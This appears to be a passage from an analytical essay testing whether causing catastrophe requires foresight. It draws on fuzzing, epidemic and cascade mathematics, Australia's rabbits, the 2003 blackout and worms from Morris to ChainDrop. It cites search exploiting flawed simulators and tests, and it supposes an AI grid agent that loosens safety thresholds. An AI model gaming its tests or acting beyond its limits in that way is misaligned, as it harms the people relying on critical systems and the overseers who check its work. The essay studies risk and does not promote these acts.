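
The evidence of a great loss of life is better for the end of the event, about two billion years ago. A study of minerals from the Belcher Islands in Canada suggests that the productivity of living things fell at least fivefold, and possibly more than 200-fold. *Uncovering a decline in Earth's adolescent biosphere*, by one of the scientists who led the study, says that "extinction is not the appropriate term", because we will probably never know which species disappeared, if any did. This loss isn't evidence that rising oxygen poisoned anything. A popular explanation is that life outgrew the supply of oxygen, but ScienceAlert reports that researchers who later studied Russian rocks dispute it.

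We can be confident that microbes transformed the atmosphere without understanding anything. The change probably killed a large share of other life, though this is far from proven.

Algeo and Shen argue that new forms of life have triggered many other extinctions, including two of the five largest of the past half-billion years. As plants spread over the land, their roots broke up rock and released nutrients. These washed into the sea and fed huge blooms of algae, and the water lost its oxygen. The evidence is indirect here too, since nobody has clearly shown that an important new group of plants appeared just before either extinction.

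A defender of premise 1 can object that all this took far too long to matter. Signs of brief rises in oxygen date from as early as 2.9 billion years ago, some 450 million years before the lasting rise. The objection works well for oxygen and plants but is weaker for plague, because the germ may have taken a very long time to evolve but then killed millions of people within a few years. Computers can also run trial and error much faster than it happens in nature.

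### Crashing programs at random

*Fuzzing* finds flaws in software by feeding it strange inputs until it crashes. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) describes early experiments in which Miller and colleagues gave random strings to 88 programs and more than 24 percent of them crashed.

Most modern fuzzers try to maximise coverage, which is how much of the program's code the inputs cause to run (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025, *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*). Such a fuzzer makes small random changes to an input, keeps the new version if it reaches code that earlier inputs didn't, and then changes that version. This solves the problem of the all-or-nothing score. A crash may require an input that gets through five checks in a row, and random inputs will almost never do that. But an input that gets through the first check runs some new code, so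 the fuzzer keeps it and makes further changes to it.

OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google has run since 2016, was fuzzing 1,320 open-source projects by August 2025. It has helped people find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs, according to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026). Even in its first months, when it covered only 47 projects, it processed 10 trillion test inputs a day (Chang, Arya and colleagues, *OSS-Fuzz*, 2017). Of the first thousand or so bugs it found, 264 were potential security flaws. OSS-Fuzz can sort these from the other bugs automatically, largely by the type of crash, but people have to work out afterwards how much harm someone could do with a flaw, because the type of crash doesn't show that.

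Fuzzing produces fewer false alarms than methods that involve understanding. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, write that AI agents that scan code often report flaws that aren't real, whereas OSS-Fuzz has a false-positive rate near zero. A fuzzer reports a flaw only when it has an input that makes the program fail.

But fuzzing also misses a lot. Shirai and colleagues studied about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions on 878 projects and found that fuzzing detects many bugs early on, often ones that were in the code before fuzzing began. Flaws deep in a program may take exponentially more tries to find than those near the surface. Kato and colleagues cite a finding that a typical bug was fixed 324 days after it was introduced, although developers usually fixed bugs within about two days of detecting them. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* warns that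 projects can still contain serious vulnerabilities after years of fuzzing. Trial and error has found thousands of ways into other people's software, but an attacker who needs a particular one can't count on finding it this way.

### Nobody can rehearse a catastrophe

Fuzzing works because each test takes a fraction of a second and the tester can restart a crashed program. Someone who wants to black out a continent for months can't test methods this way. The search for a 20-bit string can take 72 tries, and nobody could cause 72 continent-wide blackouts to compare how long each method's blackout lasts.

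Smaller trials would help less than they might seem to, because people respond to them. Suppose the owner of the secret string changes one of its bits at random after every try, and the searcher always compares strings by their current scores. When seven bits are wrong, the owner's change adds 0.3 wrong bits on average and the searcher's flip removes about 0.35, so the search stalls at around seven wrong bits. The searcher will eventually find the whole string by luck, but only after a few thousand tries instead of 72. Engineers who investigate each blackout and repair its cause should be much harder to beat than someone who changes bits at random.

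A saboteur could run the trials in a simulation instead, but search is very good at finding a simulation's mistakes. In 1997 the computer scientist Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Lehman and colleagues recount that almost perfect solutions appeared suspiciously soon. The simulator could store numbers only up to a certain size, and larger ones rolled over to zero. When the software braked with enormous force, the simulator recorded no force at all and gave the software a perfect score for limiting the force on the plane and its pilot.

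A plan for a continental blackout that succeeded in a poor simulation would probably fail on the real grid for the same kind of reason. To build a good simulation, somebody would need the same knowledge of grids and operators that a destroyer needs according to premise 1. So trial and error does little to weaken premise 1 for *deliberate* catastrophes.

Accidents are different. Feldt noticed the problem because the results looked too good. If he had trusted the score and installed the software on a ship, it could have wrecked aircraft even though everyone involved wanted them to land safely. The grid agent that loosens safety thresholds could similarly cause a catastrophe without ever testing one, because its trials only need to measure outages.

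### When a component is enough

Trial and error can find a harmful component whenever a small test, such as whether an input crashes a program or how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, happens to select for it. Whether that component is enough to cause destruction depends on what has to happen next.

A software flaw usually isn't destructive by itself. Shirai and colleagues note that Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used security software, affected about two million web servers. But someone still had to exploit it, and bringing down a society with it would have taken much more knowledge.

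In other cases the component only has to pass its own test, because the remaining steps that spread it or put it to use happen anyway. The cyanobacteria only had to get energy from sunlight, and the oxygen built up without any further selection for it. Once chemists had found CFCs, companies manufactured them and customers released them into the air. The grid agent's operators have already connected it to the grid.

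A search can make a harm much more likely than chance would, even though most things that are good at one job do no great harm. Suppose the 20 bits describe an industrial process, the score measures its output, and the process poisons a river whenever five particular bits all have their high-scoring values. A random string would poison the river one time in 32. The search ends with all 20 bits at their high-scoring values, so its result poisons the river every time, although harm to the river doesn't affect the score.

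If the poison instead required those five bits to have their low-scoring values, the search would always end in a safe place. The danger therefore depends on whether the features that raise the score also cause the harm, which the search does not reveal. With CFCs they did, because the gas's stability made it both useful and harmful.

This is a problem for the assumption in Marklund and colleagues' model that ignorance is fairly safe. The result of a search provides a lot of information about the score but none about the river.

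### Whoever built the test

Defenders of the foresight argument can reply that trial and error only seems to work without understanding, because whoever designs the test supplies the understanding. Someone had to write the secret string, so the score contained the answer from the start. Engineers who evolve a walking robot choose how to measure good walking. On this view, we should consider the person and the search together, and the person knows what the search is for.

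This is partly right. Developers who want OSS-Fuzz to test their software have to supply build instructions, choose which parts to test, and write the code that feeds inputs to those parts. Shirai and colleagues mention a survey in which even fuzzing experts reported difficulty setting up and using their tools. And someone who scores candidates by how much damage they do intends the harm, so the result is not an accident.

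However, recognising success takes much less knowledge than achieving it. Anyone can see that a program has crashed, even someone who could never work out which input would crash it. The test for success also reflects knowledge only of what it measures.

In 1997 students at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament for programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry had developed its strategy by simulated evolution. Lehman and colleagues report that it won many games by immediately playing on a square very far away. The other programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. The evolutionary search favoured whatever won games. Nobody had designed an attack on the other programs' memory, and the evolved program needed no information about memory to carry one out.

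The reply also doesn't apply to natural selection, because nobody built its test. Lehman and colleagues distinguish between experiments in which a researcher writes a measure of success and those in which digital organisms compete for resources such as computing time, as living things compete for food. The second kind has no explicit measure of success that could contain a researcher's understanding.

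Even when a test needs a builder, the builder may be an AI model. According to Kilian and Ingram, Google showed in 2023 that AI models could write and improve the code that connects a program to a fuzzer, with less effort from the program's developers. A model that does this well probably understands something about the program, but not necessarily about the people who rely on it.

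## How can a small act grow into a very large harm?

Someone may discover a new germ or a flaw in a computer program by trial and error, but one germ or flaw does little damage until it spreads. *Self-amplifying harm* grows through copying or knock-on failures, with no further work by whoever started it. If harm can grow to the scale of a civilisation this way, an agent may need to know only enough to start it, which would count heavily against premise 1.

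### Copying

Germs, rabbits and some computer programs reproduce. The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of new copies each one makes. In an epidemic, it is the average number of people each infected person infects while almost everyone can still catch the disease.

The outcome depends mainly on whether R is above or below 1. If one person brings a disease into a city and R is 0.5, that person causes half a new case on average, which leads to a quarter of a case, and so on, so the average outbreak has 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 cases. In general, the average is 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1, which is 10 cases when R is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When R is above 1, each generation is larger than the last on average, and the growth continues until something in the surroundings stops it. With R = 2, thirty doublings turn one copy into 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. If each doubling takes five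 days, this takes 150 days and requires no further action from the person who released the first copy.

In practice a disease starts to run out of people to infect. The simplest epidemic model assumes that everyone mixes at random and that nobody catches the disease twice. Let z be the share of the population that eventually catches it. Each infected person makes R contacts that could pass on the disease, so by the end the average person has been on the receiving end of Rz such contacts. If these contacts fall at random, the chance of escaping all of them is e^(−Rz). The share of people who escape is also 1 − z, so

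1 − z = e^(−Rz).

The solution is about 80 percent of the population for R = 2, and about 18 percent for R = 1.1.

A single seed can also die out by bad luck, because some copies may produce no new ones even when the average is two. Suppose the number of new copies follows a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. With R = 2, the first copy produces nothing about 14 percent of the time. Even if it does produce copies, all of its descendants may eventually die out, which raises the total chance of dying out to about 20 percent.

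| R | Average new copies in generation 30, with unlimited hosts | Chance that a single seed dies out | Share of the population reached if it takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | Certain | Does not take off |
| 1.1 | 17 | 82% | 18% |
| 1.5 | About 190,000 | 42% | 58% |
| 2 | About 1.07 billion | 20% | 80% |

The chance of dying out depends on how much the number of new copies varies from one copy to the next. If one copy in ten produces twenty new ones and the other nine produce none, R is still 2, but a chain started by a single seed dies out about 92 percent of the time.

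### Rabbits for hunting

Thomas Austin, an English settler in Australia, wanted rabbits to hunt on his estate, so he asked his family in England to send some. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) recounts that 24 arrived in Melbourne on Christmas Day 1859. Within three years there were thousands. In 1865 Austin told a local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 on his estate, as evidence of the "extraordinary fecundity of the English rabbit". Growing from 24 to 20,000 takes nearly ten doublings.

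The rabbits spread by about 100 kilometres a year, the fastest rate on record for an introduced mammal. In 50 years they covered an area 13 times the size of their native range in Spain and Portugal. Farmers abandoned land that rabbits had overrun, and rabbits still cost Australian agriculture an estimated $200 million a year.

Historians have often blamed Austin for Australia's invasive rabbits, but a recent genetic study argued that they came from several separate introductions. To settle the question, Alves and colleagues compared DNA from 187 rabbits, 62 of them from mainland Australia. Fifty-seven of those 62 belonged to a single genetic group, although they came from places thousands of kilometres apart. The other five, all from in or near Sydney, came from other introductions that had never spread far. Alves and colleagues also traced the main group to the part of England where Austin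 was born.

To start all this, Austin had to know that rabbits breed and that his family could catch some. He didn't need to know anything about the rest of the continent, because the rabbits found food, dug burrows and bred without his help.

### Failures that cause more failures

In a *cascade*, part of a network fails and its load shifts onto other parts, which may then fail as well. The same act can therefore do little harm or a great deal, depending on how much load the network is carrying. Suppose five power lines share a city's supply equally, and each can carry 100 units. If the city needs 390 units, each line carries 78. When someone cuts one line, the other four carry 97.5 each, and the city keeps its power. If the city needs 410 units, each line carries 82, and after the same cut the other four would have to carry 102.5 each, so they all fail and the city loses power.

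The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes a cascade that began with overgrown trees in Ohio. At 3:05 p.m. a high-voltage FirstEnergy line short-circuited through a tree and shut down, although it was carrying only 44 percent of its rated load. Twenty-seven minutes later a second line hit a tree. Its power shifted elsewhere, raising the load on a third line from an estimated 82 percent of its normal rating to 120 percent. The third line had touched a tree earlier that afternoon. Within ten minutes it sagged into the branches again and shut down for good.

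The load moved onto smaller lines, and sixteen of those failed too. Just before 4:06 a fourth large line shut down without touching anything. Its relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a fault, reacted to the heavy load as if it were a short circuit. Seven minutes later, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had stopped. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people, lasted up to four days in parts of the United States, and cost that country between $4 billion and $10 billion.

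For most of the afternoon, the people in FirstEnergy's control room had a badly mistaken picture of the grid. Their alarm software had failed at 2:14, and they didn't realise until about 3:45 that they had lost these lines. Engineers at neighbouring organisations used software to predict the effects of possible failures, but their analysis hadn't covered enough of FirstEnergy's lines to predict the overload on the third line.

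According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, some relays greatly widened the blackout by quickly disconnecting lines that might have held for another 20 or 30 minutes, perhaps long enough for someone to act. Looser settings on those relays could have helped. But relays also protect lines and generators from damage, which is probably one reason power came back in days rather than months. So the AI agent that loosens a grid's safety thresholds could prevent a blackout or make it worse, depending on which thresholds it loosens and what the rest of the network is doing.

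Financial markets can fail in a similar way. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then mostly recovered within an hour. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the commission that regulates American futures markets, describes a nervous afternoon on which sellers were already struggling to find buyers. One firm then used a trading program to sell 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion. Traders who profit from price differences between markets moved to other venues, and the disruption spread within minutes. This trigger was much bigger than a tree, but the program could disrupt those other markets without any information about them.

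### The same first step

To do a thousand times the damage of poisoning one well, someone who poisons wells one at a time has to find a thousand wells and get past any guards. That person needs more knowledge as the harm grows, as premise 1 assumes. When harm amplifies itself, the copier or the network spreads it, so the person who starts it doesn't need to understand how it spreads. Austin would have released his rabbits in the same way if they had never spread beyond his estate.

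This makes small cases better evidence about large ones. The rabbits and the blackout fell short of civilisation-scale damage because of the size and layout of what they spread through, not because whoever started them lacked knowledge. Rabbits couldn't cross the sea until people shipped some to New Zealand. The blackout stopped partly because disturbances weaken with distance, and partly because it reached areas with stronger and more densely connected lines, which absorbed the surges. The fourteenth-century plague, by contrast, had most of Europe to spread through.

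People try harder to stop large harms than small ones. Suppose each person with a disease infects two others on average until people notice the outbreak, and their precautions then reduce that number to 0.8. If they act after ten generations of infection, the outbreak ends with about 6,100 cases on average. If they act after twenty, it ends with about 6.3 million. The precautions end the outbreak in both cases, but the delay makes it about a thousand times larger. A saboteur might arrange such a delay, but it can also happen by chance if the disease spreads before it causes symptoms.

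A blackout may leave no time to respond. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade of outages once it has started. They can act only beforehand, by reducing the load or installing equipment that automatically cuts off some customers to keep the power on for the rest.

### Making a copier

Austin used an existing animal that evolution had equipped to survive outdoors, so one could object that the knowledge he lacked was built into the rabbits. An agent that had to make something new that copies itself would need some of that knowledge. It would have to know how its creation gets into a host, what it uses there, and how it reaches the next host.

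That is a lot of causal knowledge, but R measures only a single step, from one host to the next. To get R above 1, a designer must either understand that step or find something that works by trial and error. Neither requires knowing what happens to food supplies or hospitals after thirty steps. So the objection shows that making a copier may take narrow causal competence, which can be very hard to acquire, but it doesn't show that making one takes the rich causal model that premise 1 requires.

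The defender of the argument has a better example in mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of the molecules in all known organisms. Scientists might be able to create it in 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026). *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warned that mirror bacteria could spread widely and do irreversible harm to people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

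Speakers at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) disagreed about the threat from mirror life and said that much of the evidence needed to assess it is missing. But waiting for an outbreak to find out would be a poor plan. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise the American government to treat countermeasures as a limited fallback.

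Making a copier like mirror bacteria would take enormous knowledge, and people with the relevant expertise recognised a possible catastrophe at least a decade before anyone could cause it. This roughly fits premises 1 and 2, but it supports premise 3 less well. Most of the scientists who gave the warning were at first sceptical that mirror bacteria could pose major risks, and some had a long-term goal of creating them. A few people had raised the danger before, but nobody had analysed it thoroughly. The experts' knowledge led to a clear warning only after they set out to investigate the risk.

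### Most seeds die out

Another objection is that small acts rarely grow into large harms, and the history of rabbits in Australia supports it. The first five arrived in Sydney in 1788, and over the next 70 years people brought in and moved around many more. Most of these populations died out or stayed where they were. Alves and colleagues think Austin's rabbits succeeded because they had wild ancestors. Earlier settlers had mostly kept domestic rabbits, some tame, oddly coloured or floppy-eared, which were probably less suited to life outdoors.

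Farmers had also cleared land for pasture and killed predators by then, which made Australia easier for any rabbit to invade. But that probably isn't the whole explanation, because rabbits also became a pest in New Zealand and Tasmania in the 1860s, after decades of causing little trouble, and conditions there were very different. New Zealand received some of Austin's rabbits in that decade.

Cascades also usually stop before they grow large. Power lines often touch trees in summer, and a grid can normally withstand the loss of one or two lines. Large blackouts are rare, though more common than they would be if outage sizes followed a normal distribution (a bell curve).

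So any one careless act will probably start nothing large, but as with the million careless acts by AI systems, the chance that at least one will grows with the number of acts. At R = 1.1, a single seed dies out 82 percent of the time, but ten independent seeds all die out only 14 percent of the time. The settlers introduced enough rabbits, of enough kinds, that one of the introductions took over the continent, even though they weren't looking for a rabbit that could.

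The earlier failures could also have misled anyone trying to predict the result. In 1859 a settler could have pointed out that rabbits had done little harm in 70 years. That record was good evidence only about domestic rabbits, and nobody could have told from the number of failures alone that it was a poor guide to wild ones.

### Whether knowing that R is above 1 is already foresight

Austin boasted that his rabbits were multiplying, so he knew that they were. If knowing this (that R is above 1) amounts to foreseeing the harm, then he foresaw it, and his case doesn't count against the foresight argument.

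If R is above 1, the numbers will grow until something stops them. To foresee harm, he had to know that and also have some idea of where the growth would stop and what that many rabbits would do. With a deadly germ, the effect of large numbers is obvious, so anyone who knows that the germ kills people and that its R is above 1 has foreseen a disaster. One rabbit eats only a little grass, so the harm becomes clear only when somebody multiplies that by millions and considers that sheep need the grass too.

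This calculation is fairly easy, and there were precedents. Alves and colleagues mention a rabbit infestation in the Balearic Islands so bad that the inhabitants asked the Roman emperor for help. They also cite a Portuguese historian's account of a fifteenth-century settlement on the island of Porto Santo that people abandoned because of rabbits, all descended from one pregnant female. Anyone who knew these stories and saw Austin's rabbits multiply could have predicted serious damage to farms, though not which farms or when. So the rabbits aren't a strong case against premise 2. Austin seems to have been like the gardener who never thought of the dog. He had much of the knowledge he needed but apparently didn't connect it.

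However, an agent can start the growth without knowing R. Ships have carried insects and seeds to new countries without anyone aboard knowing they were there. Someone who measures R learns it only for one place and one set of conditions, and when R is near the threshold of 1, a small error can greatly change the forecast. An agent that estimates R at 0.9 will expect a single infection to lead to about ten cases in total. If the true figure is 1.1, the disease has an 18 percent chance of taking off, and if it does, it will infect nearly a fifth of the population.

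In a cascade, the counterpart of R is how close the whole network is to its limit at that moment. Engineers knew before 2003 that lines sagging into trees could cause blackouts, because this had helped to start two large ones in the western United States in 1996. But predicting whether a particular contact will cause a blackout requires tracking the load on many lines owned by different companies, and on the afternoon of 14 August 2003 nobody had an accurate picture of all of them. An AI that deliberately releases something it knows will multiply already has much of the information it needs to foresee the damage, but an AI that changes a setting on one overloaded grid may have none, even if it makes the change flawlessly.

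## What do computer worms that outran their authors show?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Unlike Thomas Austin, who released an animal he hadn't made, a worm's author built it, usually wants it to spread, and understands how it gets from one host to the next. If the power to do harm brings the knowledge to foresee it, worm authors ought to have that knowledge. Yet several worms have spread much further than their authors seem to have wanted.

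A worm counts against the foresight argument only if its author didn't foresee the damage, so each case depends on what the author expected. The evidence of this ranges from a court record to a few hundred bytes of code.

### One copy in seven

In October 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, began writing a worm to show how poor the security of computer networks was. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit appeals court's ruling on his conviction, he intended the worm to spread widely but use so little computing time that nobody would notice it.

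Morris saw the main danger, which was that several copies of the worm on one machine would slow it down and eventually crash it. He had the worm check whether a machine already had a copy and, if the answer was yes, normally leave it alone. Other programmers could then have protected their machines by making them always answer yes, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer. He also expected people to shut their computers down every week or two, which would clear out any copies that had built up.

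Whether this safeguard was enough depended on how often the copies ran into each other. Suppose a copy receives n "yes" answers before someone shuts down the machine it is on. It then adds about n/7 copies to machines that already have one. That is the reproduction number for extra copies, so they multiply if n exceeds seven. If n is 70, each copy leads to ten more. The one-in-seven rule only divides the reproduction number by seven, which is little help to someone whose guess at n is much too low.

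Morris's guess was much too low. He released the worm on 2 November from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and soon discovered it was reinfecting machines far faster than he had expected. He contacted a friend at Harvard, and they eventually sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help.

*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that over 60,000 computers worldwide were on the connected networks at the time. A commission at Cornell concluded that the worm had affected thousands of them, but could not confirm the newspapers' figure of 6,000. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible for Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that the commission also dismissed an industry association's damage estimate of $96 million as "grossly exaggerated". The appeals court put the cost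 at $200 to more than $53,000 per site. The GAO, which audits the US government, found that the main losses were computing time and staff time.

Morris's conviction doesn't show whether he foresaw any of this, because the court ruled that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the break-ins, not the damage. The program is better evidence, since someone who wanted to crash computers would have had no reason to include a check against repeated copying. The Cornell commission, which Morris declined to speak to, likewise found no evidence that he meant the worm to copy itself uncontrollably.

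But the commission also accused him of "reckless disregard" for the probable consequences, which it thought were clear. Defenders of the foresight argument could cite this in support of premise 2 and argue that Morris had all the knowledge he needed to foresee the damage but didn't use it well.

The reading is only half right. Morris did think about the danger before he acted, as premise 3 says an agent will, and he took a precaution against it. He was also right that extra copies crash computers. But he got one number wrong, and because of that error the worm jammed the network instead of going unnoticed. He had reason to doubt the number, and a more careful person with the same knowledge might have decided not to release the worm at all. But that person would have held back because the result was uncertain, without needing to predict it correctly.

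### Slammer's ten minutes

The Slammer worm appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) measured its growth by recording the traffic it sent to blocks of internet addresses, including one that nobody was using. Infected machines chose addresses at random, so the traffic to those blocks showed roughly how much they were sending everywhere. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second.

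At that rate, one copy would become 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes. The real worm slowed down after about three minutes because its copies were competing for the same network capacity. It still infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in total. Code Red, a 2001 worm, took about 37 minutes to double.

Slammer did its harm through the traffic it generated, which overloaded networks and knocked out database servers, though it contained no instructions to delete or steal anything. Airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed. In Bellevue, Washington, emergency call staff lost the use of their data-entry terminals.

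The worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio through a consultant's connection that bypassed the company's firewall. Operators lost a display of safety information for 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice 2003-14* (2003). The plant's control and protection functions kept working, so the commission did not consider the event significant.

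The worm's author needed only modest skill to do all this. In a fuller study, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) judge the programming decent but not remarkable. The programmer borrowed much of the code from someone else's published exploit and made three minor mistakes in the part that chose addresses. Writing the code required no knowledge of airlines or power stations.

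Slammer can't confidently be counted as an accident, because nobody knows who wrote it or why. The worm had no destructive instructions. Its author may have been experimenting, with no idea that the traffic would disrupt flights, or may have wanted to jam the internet and known that the traffic would be enough. Moore and colleagues call consequences such as the cancelled flights "unforeseen", but they had no evidence about what the author expected. Three members of their team had already predicted on theoretical grounds that worms could spread this fast, so at least an expert could have foreseen the speed.

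### Stuxnet outside Natanz

Stuxnet's developers knew far more about what they were attacking, which was the equipment that controlled uranium centrifuges at Natanz, in Iran. *Stuxnet Dossier*, a 2011 analysis by the security company Symantec, infers that they needed the design documents for this equipment and a replica to test their code on. It estimates that five to ten main developers may have worked for six months, with others managing and testing. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, examines the possibility that the worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

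This fits premise 1, which implies that deliberate sabotage takes a detailed model of the target. But the worm had also infected about 100,000 computers by late September 2010. Some 60 percent were in Iran, and Symantec recorded infected machines in more than 155 countries. Most of their owners suffered little, because the sabotage code acted only on a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. The worm's authors had good reason to try to predict the spread, since it hurt them by leading to the worm's discovery in the summer of 2010.

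The attackers had evidently thought about the worm's spread, since a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers. Symantec describes the infections outside the target as "unintentional side-effects" of the way the worm spread, but also suggests that the attackers may have accepted them in order to reach their target. The computers that controlled the centrifuges weren't connected to the internet, so the worm had to reach them through other people's machines and USB sticks.

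Drawing on interviews with participants, the journalist David Sanger reported in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012) that the United States was behind the operation and that a programming error allowed the worm to escape from Natanz. In a passage from his account quoted in Hot Air's *Revealed* (2012), officials tell President Obama that they suspect a change made by their Israeli partners. He asks whether the code could do damage outside the plant, and they give him hedged answers. If this is accurate, the people running the operation hadn't expected the worm to spread and could not confidently predict what it would do.

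The part of the story in which Stuxnet escaped from Natanz is probably wrong. The worm kept a log of the machines it had passed through, and a Symantec researcher used it to trace the infections to their origin. Grooten (2014) reports in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* that they all began outside Natanz, at five organisations with close links to Iran's nuclear programme. Errors and design flaws then caused the worm to spread widely from one of those organisations.

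So the worm did not escape from the plant, but the officials may still have been surprised by how far it spread. They may also have preferred to call the spread a mistake, especially an ally's mistake. The worm's authors, like Morris, probably foresaw the problem and set too weak a limit. The evidence is much poorer than in his case, because accepting some extra infections would have made sense for the worm's authors.

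### NotPetya and the ten billion dollars

In June 2017 a worm called NotPetya spread from the servers of a small Ukrainian software company to businesses around the world. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files, which suggests that its authors wanted destruction more than money. In February 2018 the British government blamed the Russian military. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the White House did the same hours later. Russia denies responsibility.

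The usual damage estimate is more than $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, the president's most senior cybersecurity official at the time of the attack, confirmed to the magazine Wired (quoted in Xanni, 2018). It is a round figure from one government, not an audited total.

Companies' own reports suggest the size is plausible. The drug maker Merck put its loss at about $870 million, and the shipping company Maersk at about $300 million. These two, FedEx, Saint-Gobain, Mondelēz and Reckitt Benckiser together reported losses of nearly $2.3 billion. That is hard to reconcile with another figure Axios gives, from the security company ESET, that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine. If the total was $10 billion, that would leave only $2 billion for the rest of the world. ESET may have been counting infected machines rather than money.

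The authors plainly intended the damage in Ukraine. We are less certain what they expected elsewhere, because they have never explained themselves, but they hardly needed special knowledge to foresee damage abroad. Foreign companies had offices in Ukraine that used the same software on networks that crossed borders, and a military intelligence service would know this. The White House called the attack reckless and indiscriminate, and recklessness usually means going ahead despite a known risk.

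NotPetya also hit companies in Russia, including the state oil company Rosneft. This is some evidence that the attackers didn't foresee how far the worm would spread, since they might have wanted to spare Russian companies even if they didn't care about Danish shipping. Still, the most likely explanation is that they knew it might spread abroad and accepted the risk.

### Worms in shared code

The most important self-spreading attacks of 2025 and 2026 probably belong to a family of worms called Shai-Hulud. They spread through npm, a public collection of ready-made code packages that programmers build into their own software. The worm steals the credentials of developers who install an infected package, then uses them to publish infected versions of the packages those developers maintain. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) points out that the attacker has nothing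 more to do after the first break-in.

A variant called ChainDrop appeared in August 2026. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports more than 1,300 affected packages, while Antipov (2026), in *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm*, reports 444, with a combined 2 billion downloads a month. The two counts may cover different things. Neither measures damage, and the number of infected computers must be far below 2 billion, because automated systems download the same packages repeatedly.

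AI doesn't seem essential to this kind of attack, since stolen credentials and ordinary automation are enough to keep it going. But AI has made such worms harder to spot. Amazon has warned that generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). In July the security company CrowdStrike described another npm worm, which can destroy files and whose activity resembles the normal work of an AI coding agent (Antipov, 2026, *Атака, которая выглядит как обычная работа ИИ-агента*).

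Researchers have built a worm that uses AI to make decisions human hackers would normally make. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, notes that not all experts see this as a reason to panic. If somebody released such a worm, we would have to ask what the program could foresee as well as what its author could. For ChainDrop, we only have to ask about the author, who must have wanted it to spread, because spreading is how it collects more credentials.

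### Who foresaw what

"Did the author foresee it?" can mean two things, since an author may expect a worm to spread without expecting the damage.

| Worm | Did the author expect it to spread widely? | Did the author expect the main damage? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Yes | No, he tried to prevent it | Did not foresee |
| Slammer, 2003 | Probably | Unknown | Unclear |
| Stuxnet, found 2010 | To some extent | At Natanz, yes; elsewhere, unclear | Unclear |
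| NotPetya, 2017 | In Ukraine, yes; abroad, probably | In Ukraine, yes; abroad, probably | Foresaw and did not care |
| ChainDrop, 2026 | Yes | The thefts, yes | Foresaw and did not care |

Of the five worms, only the Morris worm clearly counts against the foresight argument, though Slammer and Stuxnet might too if better evidence appeared. One in five isn't an estimate of how often authors misjudge their worms, because all five are famous, and a worm that spreads less than its author expected seldom becomes famous.

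The pattern gives some support to the view that the power to cause a catastrophe brings the knowledge to foresee it. The author who clearly failed to foresee the damage was a student working alone, while NotPetya's developers, who had a state behind them, probably knew what they were risking. Perhaps better-informed agents foresee more, and an AI able to threaten civilisation would be very well informed. Stuxnet makes this less convincing. Its developers had a replica of their target and probably months to prepare, yet they may still have misjudged how far the worm would travel. They had studied the centrifuges closely because the sabotage depended on them, but they had less need to study the laptops of people who did business with the targeted companies.

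### Why the damage stopped where it did

None of these worms came near civilisation-scale damage. Even NotPetya's $10 billion in damage was about 0.01% of the world's economic output that year. A defender of premise 1 can say that this is what the premise predicts, because authors with narrow knowledge did limited harm.

Defenders of the networks also stopped or outlasted the worms. Programmers got rid of the Morris worm within days, Microsoft patched the flaws that Stuxnet had used, and NotPetya's victims rebuilt their systems. The latest family, Shai-Hulud, has been harder to get rid of. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that a known version of the worm reappeared in four npm releases in September 2026, after a gap of 111 days, but npm still works and programmers still use it.

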